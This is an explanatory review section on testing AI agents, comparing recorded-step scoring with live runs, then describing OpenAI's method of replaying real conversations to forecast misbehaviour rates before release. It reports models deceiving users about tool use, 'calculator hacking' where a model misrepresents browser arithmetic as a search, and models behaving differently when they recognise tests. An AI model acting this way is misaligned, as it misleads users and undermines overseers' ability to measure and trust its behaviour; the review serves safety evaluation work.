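Scoring whole tasks makes the problem worse. *UItron* (2025) notes that one failed step fails the whole task offline, while a live agent can explore and recover. If an agent had an 80% chance of matching each recorded step, independently of the others, it would match all 18 steps of an 18-step task less than 2% of the time. It could succeed far more often when live if many of the mismatches were harmless.

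In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on phone tasks that older adults had described in their own words. They ran 130 tasks live and scored the other 119 against human recordings, which they merged so that several routes to the goal could count as correct. Every model did worse on the recorded tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, scored 76% on the live tasks and 16% on the recorded ones.

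The ranking changed too. Among the four models built specifically to operate phones, UI-Venus-1.5 came first on the recorded tasks, with 31%, but last on the live ones, with 51%, missing third place by one task. Zhan and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the recorded tasks came from different apps and included payments and travel bookings. Another model scored the live results, and its scores matched those of human judges in 93% of the cases they checked.

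Tests on recorded tasks may predict live success better if they accept several actions at each step. *OpenCUA* (2025) uses 100 recorded desktop tasks with more than one correct choice per step, and reports a clear positive relation between scores on them and live success. The live agents were limited to 15 steps, which left them little time to recover from mistakes. With a higher limit, the ability to recover would matter more, and tests on recorded steps don't measure it.

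### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A conversation can serve as the prefix of a takeover test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI samples real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and lets the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

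OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the rates after release. The median error over all the releases it forecast was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7.

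Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a rough forecast can produce a high correlation here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. A harder test is whether replay predicts better than assuming that the rates will be the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better.

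Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Changes that large matter most to a developer, though nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The rates should then have matched the real ones, so any difference came from the test setup, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

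That result is also evidence about whether it matters whose text the model continues. The conversations recorded after release contain GPT-5.4's own earlier replies, while the ones used for the forecast contain an older model's. If GPT-5.4 had behaved very differently after its own text, its rates of misbehaviour on the two sets should have differed greatly. The difference was modest, although a change in users between the two periods could have hidden part of the effect. The grader looked for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so the finding may not extend to factual mistakes like those in the Maxwell and cheeseburger examples.

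Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. At first, a third model, asked to identify the real run in each pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulator was given access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

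Responses can be convincing but wrong, just as simulated traffic can look realistic but be inaccurate. The original run is also less useful when the new model acts differently. More direct evidence comes from GPT-5.4, which misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in employees' real use.

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is rarely a concern in robot testing. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations are. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from conventional evaluations.

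The method can still miss rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors also lack recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but about 64% of the time the replays still showed which of two models behaved better.
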